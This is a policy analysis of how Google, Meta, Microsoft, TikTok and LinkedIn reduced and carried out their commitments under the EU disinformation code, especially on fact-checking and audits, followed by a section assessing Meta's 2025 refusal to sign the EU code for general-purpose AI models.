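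Google was still selling political ads when it signed the form, but it planned to stop before October 2025, when most of a new EU law on political advertising would begin to apply. So while it could still sell these ads, it gave up its promises to label them, check who paid for them and keep a searchable archive. Google had argued that the new law's broad definitions made political ads hard to identify reliably at scale. Democracy Reporting International replies that Google still has to identify them to ban them. That reply is convincing, and the difficulty Google described gives outsiders good reason to want figures on how well the ban works.

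Commitment 4 is the one commitment the new law makes pointless, because it asked signatories to agree on a common definition of political advertising and the law now provides one. Meta and LinkedIn both gave this reason for dropping it. Democracy Reporting International would have kept it to prevent inconsistent enforcement, but a second definition beside the legal one would hardly help. Meta also called Commitment 5 redundant, which is harder to accept, since that commitment is about applying the rules consistently and telling advertisers what they are. Meta kept the rest of the chapter almost intact.

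### Meta and TikTok keep fact-checking, with conditions

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with a system like X's Community Notes. According to Lacourt (2025), in *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*, Mark Zuckerberg set up the programme in 2016 after accusations that the company had spread disinformation around Donald Trump's first election. The change did not apply in the EU. The Commission said the next day that Meta would have to send it a risk assessment before changing its policy there, according to Agence Europe's *If Meta platform changes its content management policy in EU*.

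Thirteen days after the announcement, Meta signed a form that kept nine fact-checking measures each for Facebook and Instagram. It dropped only two that it could have kept, both on a shared repository of fact-checks, because the signatories had never agreed on the repository's scope or funding. But Meta attached a reservation to the whole fact-checking chapter, saying that it covered Meta's current practices in the EU and that Meta would keep under review whether to change it, for example if it deployed Community Notes.

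Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025) records that Facebook used more than 150,000 fact-checking articles in the second half of 2024 to label over 27 million pieces of content in the EU and reduce their spread. Meta repeated its reservation in the same report.

Meta's reservation changes little legally, because any signatory can withdraw from a measure. But it makes the promise less useful to fact-checkers, many of whom depend heavily on money from platforms and have to decide whether to hire people. Meta also dropped Measure 18.1, on design that slows the spread of false stories, and two measures on fact-check labels and warnings. It promised to continue the practices and said the measures overlapped entirely with the fact-checking chapter, so they would have been audited twice. Dropping them is harmless while Meta stays in that chapter, but if it used its reservation to leave, little in the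 code would still bind it on fact-checking.

Fact-checkers doubt that Community Notes would be an adequate replacement. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Statement on Platforms' Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found no evidence that the notes significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts on Twitter. It also cites 2023 MIT research in which warning labels reduced both belief in false content and its spread. The network is not neutral, because its members would lose work if Meta made the change. But the 2024 study also found that the notes respond slowly to viral posts, which fits the delays built into X's rating system.

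TikTok kept eight fact-checking measures on the condition that "other Signatories providing similar services do likewise". The condition makes some sense, since fact-checking costs money and false stories spread easily between platforms, so one platform's work is worth more when its rivals do the same. But TikTok didn't name those services. YouTube, which also competes for short-video viewers, had left the chapter two days before TikTok signed, so if YouTube counts as a similar service, the condition was already unmet.

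TikTok seems to have watched Meta more closely than Google, and Democracy Reporting International thought TikTok would probably follow if Meta withdrew. Fact-checking on the largest social networks in the code therefore depended heavily on Meta's plans for Community Notes. When some platforms withdraw, those that remain have more false stories to deal with, so a commitment that lapses when competitors leave is weakest when the public most needs it.

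### Why the audit made dropping a measure attractive

Before July 2025, the DSA did not require an audit of these commitments, so Bing's auditor gave no opinion on codes of conduct in its 2024 report (Microsoft, 2024). A platform that failed to keep a commitment risked little more than criticism from fact-checkers and campaigners.

After the code's conversion, each measure a very large platform had signed up to could lead to a negative finding in a published audit, but the platform could remove a measure by writing a sentence or two in a form. It would still have a general duty to reduce systemic risks, but under that duty it chooses its own measures and assembles its own evidence. A cautious compliance department would drop any measure it could not easily prove it was following, even if the company intended to continue the practice.

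Meta withdrew from four advertising measures because it could not supply the accompanying figures, but wrote that the policies themselves would continue. Bing called some measures impracticable "in the context of the audit", partly because compliance did not depend on Bing alone. Google did not mention audits in its entries on fact-checking, but later linked its revised list to the code's move under the DSA.

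LinkedIn made the most detailed objection. It complained that the meaning of terms in the code such as "meaningful" and "media literacy" depends on circumstances, while auditors want a fixed limit. To be audited on the DSA's phrase "without undue delay", LinkedIn had to set one time limit for every case, although a natural disaster might excuse a longer delay. It also complained that auditors report trivial faults, and argued that having to deal with every recommendation distracts its management from more serious risks.

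Democracy Reporting International calls the audit argument weak, because the code's measures come with indicators and are often more specific than the DSA. For media literacy, one indicator is simply the number of times users saw the platform's material. The group has the better case on vagueness. LinkedIn's example of a vague phrase comes from the DSA, which LinkedIn can't opt out of and its auditor has to check anyway. The complaint about trivial findings is more serious, since every extra measure gives an auditor more chances to find a minor fault. But this is a problem with how auditors work, and the Commission could address it with the guidance LinkedIn asked for.

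The DSA's audit duty does not explain every cut. Microsoft Advertising is not a very large platform, so the duty does not apply to it, yet its list of commitments shrank by the largest percentage. It used a simplified form for smaller signatories, which may account for part of the fall. It also dropped a commitment to share good practice with the rest of the advertising industry, saying that its existing efforts already matched the spirit of cooperation.

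The same companies accepted the conversion of the hate-speech code that month, which Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* called paradoxical. As with X, the likely reason is that the hate-speech code adds little to their existing duties, whereas no law requires them to pay fact-checkers.

Meta's services lost the smallest share of their measures in the count, but its auditor may not check every measure still on the list. Meta reserved the right to define the audit benchmarks in advance, taking into account some or all of the measures under each commitment.

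### Promises that were no longer relevant

The platforms' best general defence is that some promises made in 2022 were bound to stop making sense. The code itself had changed. Commitment 44 obliged very large platforms to pay for an audit, and TikTok marked it as removed from the code, which probably explains why some accounts list 44 commitments and others 43. Commitment 39 concerned a first report that signatories had long since delivered, and much of Commitment 41 concerned creating indicators that already existed.

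The defence is also fairly convincing for Commitment 27, which every platform dropped. The commitment was to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to data. Google, Meta, TikTok and Bing pointed to forthcoming rules on vetted researchers under Article 40 of the DSA, and Google feared that the two systems would conflict. It was reasonable for the companies to wait to see what the law would require before they paid for a separate system. Democracy Reporting International regretted the loss because the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, had already made progress on such a body.

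The law doesn't always replace everything in a commitment. LinkedIn also left Commitment 26, on access to public data, and noted that Article 40(12) of the DSA has similar requirements. The article gives researchers a right to the data, but the code also asked platforms to report how many researchers applied and how many they accepted. According to Democracy Reporting International, the reports under the code were the only source of those numbers.

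Other withdrawals removed less than they appeared to. The group criticised Google for leaving Measure 18.1, which required platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems. But Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Bing all kept Commitment 19, which requires them to explain the main criteria those systems use to rank content.

Relevance still can't explain all of the fall in commitments. The political advertising chapter has 28 measures, so even if TikTok had signed every one in 2022, at least 14 of the 42 measures it dropped came from other chapters. The defence is weakest on fact-checking, where the cuts were deepest and no new law had taken over the task. The fact-checkers' network points out that the platforms helped write these provisions and accepted them when they were purely voluntary. It also maintains that all the platforms had fallen short of their earlier promises,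 so some of the 2025 cuts may have brought their lists of commitments closer to what they were doing.

### After January 2025

The code's conversion in July 2025 gave the remaining commitments more force, but it could not restore those that the platforms had removed.

Later reports show no second round of cuts up to early 2026. Meta filed its report for the first half of 2025, available on the code's transparency website, disinfocode.eu, under its January form for the same four services. Meta said in a later report that it still banned ads containing material that outside fact-checkers had rated false. TikTok also continued to cite its January 2025 form. In its March 2026 report, *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), LinkedIn made the same choices on users and researchers as in 2025.

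These reports suggest that, for at least a year, neither Meta nor TikTok used the exit option it had written into its form, but they do not establish what happened later in 2026. Google and LinkedIn had already left the fact-checking chapter, and nothing in the reports indicates that they returned.

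## How far platforms carried out their fact-checking commitments

X gave up all its commitments under the disinformation code at once. How much that mattered depends partly on how far the companies that stayed carried out theirs. Fact-checking is a good test of those companies because no law required platforms to work with fact-checkers, and the fact-checkers saw some of the results firsthand.

The three commitments in the code's fact-checking chapter are to cooperate with fact-checkers (Commitment 30), use their work in the service (31) and give them the information they need, such as how far a false post has spread (32).

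Three reviews have examined how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok carried out these commitments. All three mainly cover 2024, before the companies shortened their lists of commitments in January 2025.

### Ratings by researchers

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reviewed platforms' compliance with the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in the first half of 2024. According to *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), two reviewers examined each service's report under the code using set questions. They asked whether the platform had named its fact-checking partners, whether it said how many posts it had acted on because of their work, and whether they could confirm the figures from public sources. The reviewers then compared their answers, and each company received a grade of low, partial or high for each commitment.

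The researchers called this grade "compliance", but it mostly measures how complete and checkable a company's reporting was. A platform that did good work but reported it badly would get a low grade. To learn how the partnerships worked in practice, EDMO also surveyed 91 experts. Forty-one of them answered the questions on fact-checking, covering 50 agreements with platforms.

| Company | Cooperation (30) | Use of fact-checks (31) | Information (32) | Fact-checkers' overall experience | Agreements assessed |
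|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | High | High | Low | Good/fair | 6 |
| Meta | Partial | Partial | Low | Good/fair | 36 |
| TikTok | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | 4 |
| Microsoft | Low | Low | Low | Fair/poor | 4 |

Google received high grades because it described in some detail how it displayed fact-checks, including A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of users who are shown a feature with that of users who are not. Microsoft did worst on every commitment, although Botan and Meyer say this should be read in light of the particular risks of its services. No company did better than "partial" on giving fact-checkers information.

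*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, covers the company reports published in 2024 and early 2025. It uses the same survey answers as EDMO's study, from 41 fact-checking experts in 21 EU countries, so it doesn't independently confirm EDMO's findings. It also lowers both of Google's high grades to "partial". The later company reports may explain the change. However, both publications use the same wording to describe how Google used fact-checks, citing systematic integration with panels and A/B testing, so the same evidence evidently supported either grade.

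The survey has little data on any company except Meta. TikTok's poor marks are based on four agreements, and no respondent had an agreement with LinkedIn. Botan and Meyer wrote that fact-checkers rated their overall experience with Bing as "fair", but Botan later described the same four ratings as predominantly "poor". Botan acknowledges that the sample is too small to be statistically representative of any country or of the EU.

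The complaints about a lack of information are more convincing, because fact-checkers made them about all the companies and the companies' own reports contain little to contradict them. Fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led to a label or reduced a post's reach. One respondent said the only available figures were in the platforms' reports, which fact-checkers could not verify. Another called Meta's programme outstanding among the platforms, but said yearly contracts made it hard to keep a consistent team.

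Botan concludes that cooperation was "more performative than substantive". That seems right for Microsoft and for access to data, but it is too harsh on Meta, whose partners rated the cooperation as good or fair. Botan also argues that the partnerships "are not operational" because fact-checkers can't see how far Meta and other platforms reduce a post's visibility. This secrecy is a serious fault because it prevents outsiders from measuring the effect of fact-checks, but it doesn't show that they had no effect.

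Many of the people surveyed also had a financial interest in the companies they were rating, which could have biased their answers in either direction. A fact-checker might rate a platform generously because it pays them, or harshly in the hope of a better contract. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, so some respondents probably answered after Meta had announced the end of its American programme. EDMO depends on EU funding, and Botan belongs to one of EDMO's national hubs, though the study declares no competing interests.

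### The fact-checkers' own review

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents more than 60 fact-checking organisations, has a clear financial interest, since platforms pay some of its members and it wants platforms to pay more. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, published in September 2025, covers the second half of 2024. It compares the companies' reports with what EFCSN's members knew of their own dealings with the companies. Its judgements need some caution, but many of the facts come from the companies' own figures.

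Google's entry in the fact-checking chapter was the shortest. Google and YouTube wrote "not subscribed", although they had been signed up to most of the chapter's measures throughout the six months the report covered. They dropped those measures in January 2025, before the report was due, and acted as if this also ended their duty to report on the previous six months. According to EFCSN, YouTube had earlier listed agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that worked in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia.

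EFCSN also maintains that YouTube made no effort to integrate fact-checks, although Botan and Meyer gave Google a high grade. The assessments differ partly because Botan and Meyer's grade combined YouTube with Google Search, which did show fact-checks. They also graded what Google had written, while EFCSN drew on its members' experience of YouTube. EFCSN does give Google credit for funding a database of fact-checks for the 2024 European elections, to which more than 40 organisations contributed.

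Microsoft had previously cited a single agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times. EFCSN objected that Microsoft was presenting a subscription to AFP's fact-checking service as cooperation across most of Europe. The criticism led Microsoft to drop the misleading claim, but its next report was less informative. Microsoft wrote only that Bing had agreements with independent organisations, without naming them or giving their number.

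LinkedIn relied on Reuters to cover 21 languages. Reuters reviewed 106 pieces of content in the half-year, about four a week, on a service with some 52 million logged-in EU users a month. That was down from 252 in Microsoft's first report and 146 in the previous report. LinkedIn could answer that a professional network has fewer false posts to check, but the number would also have fallen if LinkedIn had sent Reuters less content. EFCSN did praise LinkedIn for sending Reuters live links, which let Reuters see whether a post later disappears.

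TikTok had more partners and was adding countries, but it used their work almost entirely internally. Its moderators consulted fact-checkers' verdicts when deciding whether to remove a video, and in most cases fewer than 1% of removals were linked to a verdict. That figure may understate the fact-checkers' influence if moderators apply an earlier verdict to later copies of a video under TikTok's general rules. EFCSN prefers labels to removals because a label gives users more information and leaves the video up.

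Meta performed best. It listed 29 partners covering every EU country except Malta and let them choose most of what they checked, though they could not check politicians. EFCSN calls the programme "best-in-class in many respects". The network has an interest in the programme, so its assessment may be generous, but Meta's figures also show a much larger operation than any other company's. On Instagram, 43,000 fact-checking articles led to labels on 2.2 million pieces of content in the EU in six months. Facebook's total was about twelve times higher.

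The platforms' best evidence that fact-checking changes behaviour is the percentage of people who decide not to share a post after seeing a warning. Meta reported 47% on Facebook and 46% on Instagram for posts that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. TikTok reported 32% for videos carrying its "unverified" label. But people abandon some shares without any warning, and the companies' figures don't show how many. An A/B test could measure the warning's effect by comparing the rates with and without it.

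EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit organisation that studies disinformation, sees this as a flaw in the code itself. It argues that the code defines neither success nor failure, so companies report how many labels they applied or accounts they banned. The value of stopping ten harmful incidents depends on whether there would otherwise have been ten or a hundred. EU DisinfoLab also objects that the code has no penalties for selective reporting or broken promises, a gap that the yearly audits only partly fill.

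### A dispute about the benefits of signing

In the code's preamble, platforms agreed to sign up to all commitments relevant to their services if they wanted to use the code as evidence of reducing risk under the DSA. Based on its review, EFCSN argues that fact-checking must be relevant because platforms had for years described it as central to their efforts. It concludes that companies that dropped fact-checking should lose the benefit of being signatories. EFCSN adds that LinkedIn's main excuse, that the measures were disproportionate to its risks, does not appear in the preamble as a reason for declining a commitment.

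This is a good argument against letting a company claim credit for the whole code after dropping a chapter. The European Commission's wording also supports it. In March 2026, the Commission called the code a benchmark for very large platforms that "adhere to and comply with its Commitments". But EFCSN goes too far in saying that leaving parts of the code is in many cases evidence of breaking the law, because the DSA allows platforms to reduce risks by other means.

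It is also hard to tell how much of the platforms' fact-checking resulted from the code. Meta started its fact-checking programme in 2016, two years before the code's first version. Botan argues that platforms keep fact-checkers in Europe because they have to, and compares this with Meta's decision to end the programme in the United States. The comparison suggests that European rules matter, but the DSA is probably a stronger influence than the code. The Commission had told Meta to submit a risk assessment before changing its policy in the EU, and it could have told a platform outside the code to do the same.

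Signing the code did produce reports. Without them, EFCSN could not have found that Microsoft counted the same agreement 41 times or that LinkedIn's checks fell by more than half. X is outside the code and files no such reports.

### Google removes fact-check snippets

In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop showing fact-check snippets in search results. When someone searched for a claim that a fact-checker had debunked, a snippet could show the claim and the verdict. Google took this information from ClaimReview, a standard set of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages. Fact-checkers' articles can still appear as ordinary links.

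By Google's own count, the snippets produced over 120 million impressions in the EU every six months, or roughly 650,000 a day. An impression means only that a snippet appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read one or changed their minds was certainly lower. Even so, the snippets were one of the few ways a very large service showed fact-checkers' conclusions to people who were looking for the claim.

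Google made the announcement in a blog post for web developers. EFCSN's September review states that Google did not inform the task force that runs the code. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025), which it filed as a signatory, qualifies this with "to our knowledge". EFCSN chairs the task force's group on fact-checking, so it would probably have heard if Google had raised the matter in that group. EFCSN says that it told the Commission about the decision.

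Google had left the fact-checking chapter five months before it removed the snippets, so the removal broke none of its remaining fact-checking commitments. If it had stayed, it would have needed to explain the change in its reports and, from July, to an auditor. The removal weakened the justification Google gave in January for leaving, which was that Search offered users other ways to judge accuracy. The snippets were among the clearest examples.

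EFCSN has a smaller financial interest in this case than in the others because fact-checkers had supplied the tags for free, though they did stand to lose visibility and perhaps readers. Bing still used ClaimReview, and EFCSN complained that its reliance on unpaid work could not last and fell short of Microsoft's promise of fair payment. Google's decision showed that a company with no contract with fact-checkers can stop using their work without breaching one.

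### The reports of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 the Commission announced the first reports since the disinformation code became a DSA code of conduct. The reports cover July to December 2025. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok took part, as did fact-checkers, researchers, campaign groups and advertising bodies. Large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year.

The companies did not agree to report on more when the code gained its new legal status. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), its seventh under the 2022 code, still follows the form the company signed in January 2025. Google, which by then had been outside the fact-checking chapter for more than a year, reported on Search, YouTube and its advertising business. It wrote that it had welcomed the code's approach of bringing different groups together, and promised to keep working with regulators on the DSA with full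 respect for freedom of expression.

In its defence, TikTok said it removed more than 98% of the videos that broke its "Integrity and Authenticity" rules before anyone reported them, and it presented its work under the code as proof of a strong commitment to fighting disinformation. This worldwide figure is high, but it doesn't measure how far TikTok carried out its fact-checking commitments. It counts only videos that TikTok identified as breaking its rules, so it leaves out any that the company missed. TikTok can also remove a video before anyone reports it but after many people have watched it.

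The EFCSN accuses some companies of abandoning the code while still presenting themselves as active members. This fairly describes Google's position on fact-checking, though Google kept other parts of the code.

### What the auditors could check

Audits could settle some of these disputes, because the DSA gives auditors access to a platform's internal data. Auditors can therefore verify Meta's figures, which fact-checkers can't do. Because of the timing, however, the audits so far have not covered most of the code.

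Google's second audit, which Ernst & Young carried out, covered the year to 31 May 2025. The disinformation code became auditable a month later. According to Google, the only DSA code that applied to its services in that period was the one on illegal hate speech, which applied only to YouTube.

Auditors got their first practice with that code. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that the 2025 audit reports of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube included results on the code's commitments. TikTok's audit report did not yet include such results, and X did not report them commitment by commitment.

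In that round, 19 of the 21 services whose audits had come out received a negative overall opinion, but only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. Readers can therefore learn little about any single commitment from the overall opinion and need the auditor's finding on that commitment.

The 2025–2026 audits are the first due to cover the disinformation code. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that platforms were publishing them at the end of 2026 and that some were still missing on 1 December. They also warned that the documents do not establish whether companies keep their users safe.

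Google, Bing and LinkedIn are no longer signed up to the fact-checking chapter, so their auditors have no fact-checking commitments to test. Meta's auditor can compare the company's contracts with the countries and languages Meta is supposed to cover, and check whether its labels appear as Meta says. TikTok's auditor must first decide whether the company is still bound, because TikTok made its promise conditional on similar platforms doing the same. It is harder to test whether fact-checkers' pay is "fair", because an auditor needs a standard of fairness. Neither audit will measure whether fact-checking led fewer people to believe false stories.

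The usefulness of audits will depend largely on who sets the standard. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Meta reserved the right to define its own benchmarks for its commitments under the code. An auditor who applies Meta's definition of cooperation with fact-checkers could give a positive opinion from which fact-checkers learn very little.

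A negative audit opinion may not change much either. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that after FTI Consulting criticised X more severely than other auditors had criticised their clients, X hired another firm, BDO, for its next audit instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after rejecting its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Pornhub still refused to introduce them. Both cases concerned duties that, unlike promises under the code, are backed by large fines.

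The Commission has begun evaluating the DSA, including its codes of conduct, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Companies, researchers and the public can submit evidence until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish by November 2027.

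## Meta declines the code for general-purpose AI models, 2025

The disinformation code asked platforms to do things that no law required, such as paying fact-checkers, but the Commission presented the AI model code as a guide to duties already in the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the AI model code in July 2025, arguing mainly that it went well beyond those duties.

### How independent experts wrote the code

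The European Commission started work on the code in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. More than 1,400 people from companies, universities, campaign groups, rightsholders and member states took part. They sent in over 1,600 written submissions during three rounds of consultation. AI developers could only comment on drafts that the experts wrote, whereas platforms had helped write the disinformation code.

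The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The experts missed it after several stakeholders pushed back against the drafts, according to *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a commentary by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

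The code was shorter by then. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of the most advanced models, and the final code contains ten such commitments. The copyright chapter went from six measures to five, according to *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The code may not have become easier to follow, since drafters can shorten a list by merging its items.

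Some members of the European Parliament thought the code had become too lenient. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reports that a group of them wrote a letter complaining about late changes, which they said had removed provisions on public transparency and weakened others on risk assessment. They added that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes. The group included Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, who said separately that developers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code.

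### What the three chapters ask

The final code has 40 measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The transparency chapter is the simplest. A signatory fills in a standard form for each model, covering its licence, its intended uses, how the company trained it, and the computing power and energy involved. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the form requires only categories of data sources. The AI Office gets the information meant for regulators only if it asks.

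The copyright chapter builds on an exception in EU law that lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out. Under the chapter, which is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory promises to:

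- keep a written copyright policy and put someone in charge of it;
- leave paywalls intact, and skip websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers;
- respect opt-outs when it crawls the web, including those in robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to avoid;
- take proportionate technical steps to stop its models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material;
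- name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints.

The safety and security chapter is much longer, although its lead authors expected it to concern only five to fifteen companies. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy hosted by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the text and a statement by those authors. A signatory first adopts a framework for managing systemic risk. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, which must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back. By the time it releases the model, it must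 give the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

The company also has to protect the model from theft. The chapter describes one kind of attacker as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

The chapter leaves the most important judgement to each company, which chooses its own limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees some protection in the rule that companies must set these limits beforehand and can't relax them just before a launch. It also considers the chapter far stricter than current industry practice. That would explain why a company might dislike it, but Meta's complaint was about the law.

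### Kaplan's statement

On 4 February 2025, while experts were still drafting the code, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called it "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible*. Kaplan also claimed that it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models.

On 18 July, eight days after the final version came out, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code creates legal uncertainty for developers and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not identify the measures.

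TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reports that Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". This request to delay the rules is poor support for the claim that the code goes beyond them.

The Commission answers that the code helps companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones". After Meta's announcement, a spokesperson told Politico that the code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and that companies that chose other ways to comply risked closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

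The answer is correct but doesn't settle the matter, because a voluntary code can include commitments that go beyond the law even though it can't impose obligations. Whether this code does depends on its individual measures. The table compares the measures most open to Kaplan's charge with the Act.

| Measure in the code | Closest duty in the AI Act | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Evaluate the model (Article 55) | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
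| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | The access, and protection from retaliation |
| Deadlines for incident reports (Measure 9.3) | Report serious incidents without undue delay (Article 55) | Limits of 2 to 15 days for the first report |
| Respect for opt-outs (Measure 1.3) | Identify and respect opt-outs (Article 53) | Robots.txt by name, and other methods still to be agreed |
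| Safeguards against infringing output (Measure 1.4) | Have a copyright policy (Article 53) | Technical steps covering what the model generates |
| Complaints from rightsholders (Measure 1.5) | Have a copyright policy (Article 53) | A contact and a complaints procedure |
| Search engines (Measure 1.3(5)) | None | Encouragement only |

### External evaluation

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, gave more detail than Kaplan. Its statement *AI Act* (2025), issued the day the code appeared, calls the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and uses external evaluations as its example.

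The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but doesn't mention outsiders. The closest provision is *Recital 114*, which mentions adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". That wording would let a company do all the testing itself. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* made the same point about an early version of the code. DLA Piper reports that the requirement stayed in the code despite discussions about removing it.

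The critics are therefore right that the code asks for something the Act does not clearly require, though the drafters did soften it. A signatory can do without outside testers if its model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The comparison model can be one of the signatory's own older models, so minor releases would often be exempt. A company trying to build the most capable model on the market would seldom qualify for the first exception, even though such models most need outside testing.

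The requirement also arguably fits the Act's purpose. The words "as appropriate" don't give the company a free choice, and a company that tests its own flagship model has an interest in the result. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, outside testing could well be the appropriate kind. I think the measure is at the outer edge of Article 55 rather than "far beyond" it.

Measure 3.5 is a better example for Kaplan, though critics have said less about it. After release, signatories must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. A company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. These protections are useful to researchers but hard to derive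 from a duty to assess and reduce risk. The exception for models no riskier than a safe one also applies here.

Meta has often published its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. The code's requirements for such releases are lighter than Kaplan's February remark suggested. Publishing the weights counts as a way of giving evaluators access, and the duty to protect a model from theft ends once the weights are public. But a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded, and it can't count on users to keep its filters in place. It would therefore have to show that a very capable model was safe enough without those safeguards, which is difficult. This difficulty comes mostly from the nature of open releases, and it would exist without the code, because Article 55 also requires developers to reduce systemic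 risks.

### The copyright measures

CCIA thought the copyright chapter had worsened during drafting. It objected to the complaints procedure, to "specific requirements for search engines" and to a vague process for developing new ways to opt out.

The complaint about search engines is mistaken. Publishers worry that if they opt out of AI training, their pages will also disappear from search results. Measure 1.3(5) encourages companies that run search engines to prevent this but does not require them to. The measure mainly affects Google and Microsoft, which both signed the code.

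CCIA is right that the complaints procedure goes beyond what the law requires. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the law, requires a policy to comply with copyright law and respect opt-outs, but does not mention complaints. The addition is small, since a signatory need only provide a contact and act on well-founded complaints within a reasonable time, and may reject those that are manifestly unfounded. Meta already has to handle reports of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, so its lawyers might worry less about the extra work than about a record of complaints helping a rightsholder in court.

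CCIA's statement did not mention Measure 1.4. Article 53 concerns a developer's own policy, whereas the measure extends to what a model produces inside another company's product. A developer could fairly argue that the other company should be responsible for that output. But a model that reproduces a copyrighted novel does so because of how its developer trained it, and the developer is best placed to prevent that.

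Rightsholders read Article 53 very differently from CCIA. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, rejected "any claim that the Code of Practice strikes a fair and workable balance" and called on the Commission to enforce Article 53 meaningfully. The disagreement shows how much Article 53 leaves open. Meta's claim that the code goes beyond the Act depended on a narrow reading of the article, whose scope no court had yet defined.

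### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan's other reason, legal uncertainty, has some basis in the code's text. Besides robots.txt, signatories must respect other opt-out methods that are widely adopted and "generally agreed" through discussions that the EU had yet to organise, so a company signing in July 2025 could not know which methods those would be. The safety chapter also requires its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose, so a signatory can't rely on the literal wording. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters had removed detail on what a risk framework should contain, leaving "a lack of clarity".

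Signing also gives no protection against copyright claims. The copyright chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law and that signatories remain liable under each member state's rules.

But most of this uncertainty comes from the Act or from copyright law, and Meta still faces it as a non-signatory. The people who drafted the safety chapter complained that the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of the computing used in training), could soon cover hundreds of models. In some places the code makes the law clearer. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", the phrase that LinkedIn found hard to turn into a fixed limit under the DSA. The code gives a company two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity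 breach and ten for a death.

CCIA's statement contains a more coherent version of the objection, that signatories are "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". The AI Office checks signatories against the code, so if the code requires more than the Act, they have in practice accepted the extra work. The Commission expects companies that refuse to sign to compare their measures with the code, which reduces their advantage. But they can still argue from the Act's shorter text that a particular measure isn't required, which a signatory can't easily do.

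On 10 July CCIA protested that the Commission had still not published its guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover. According to Kroet, the Commission published further guidance on Friday 18 July, the day Meta announced its refusal. Meta can hardly have studied it properly before deciding.

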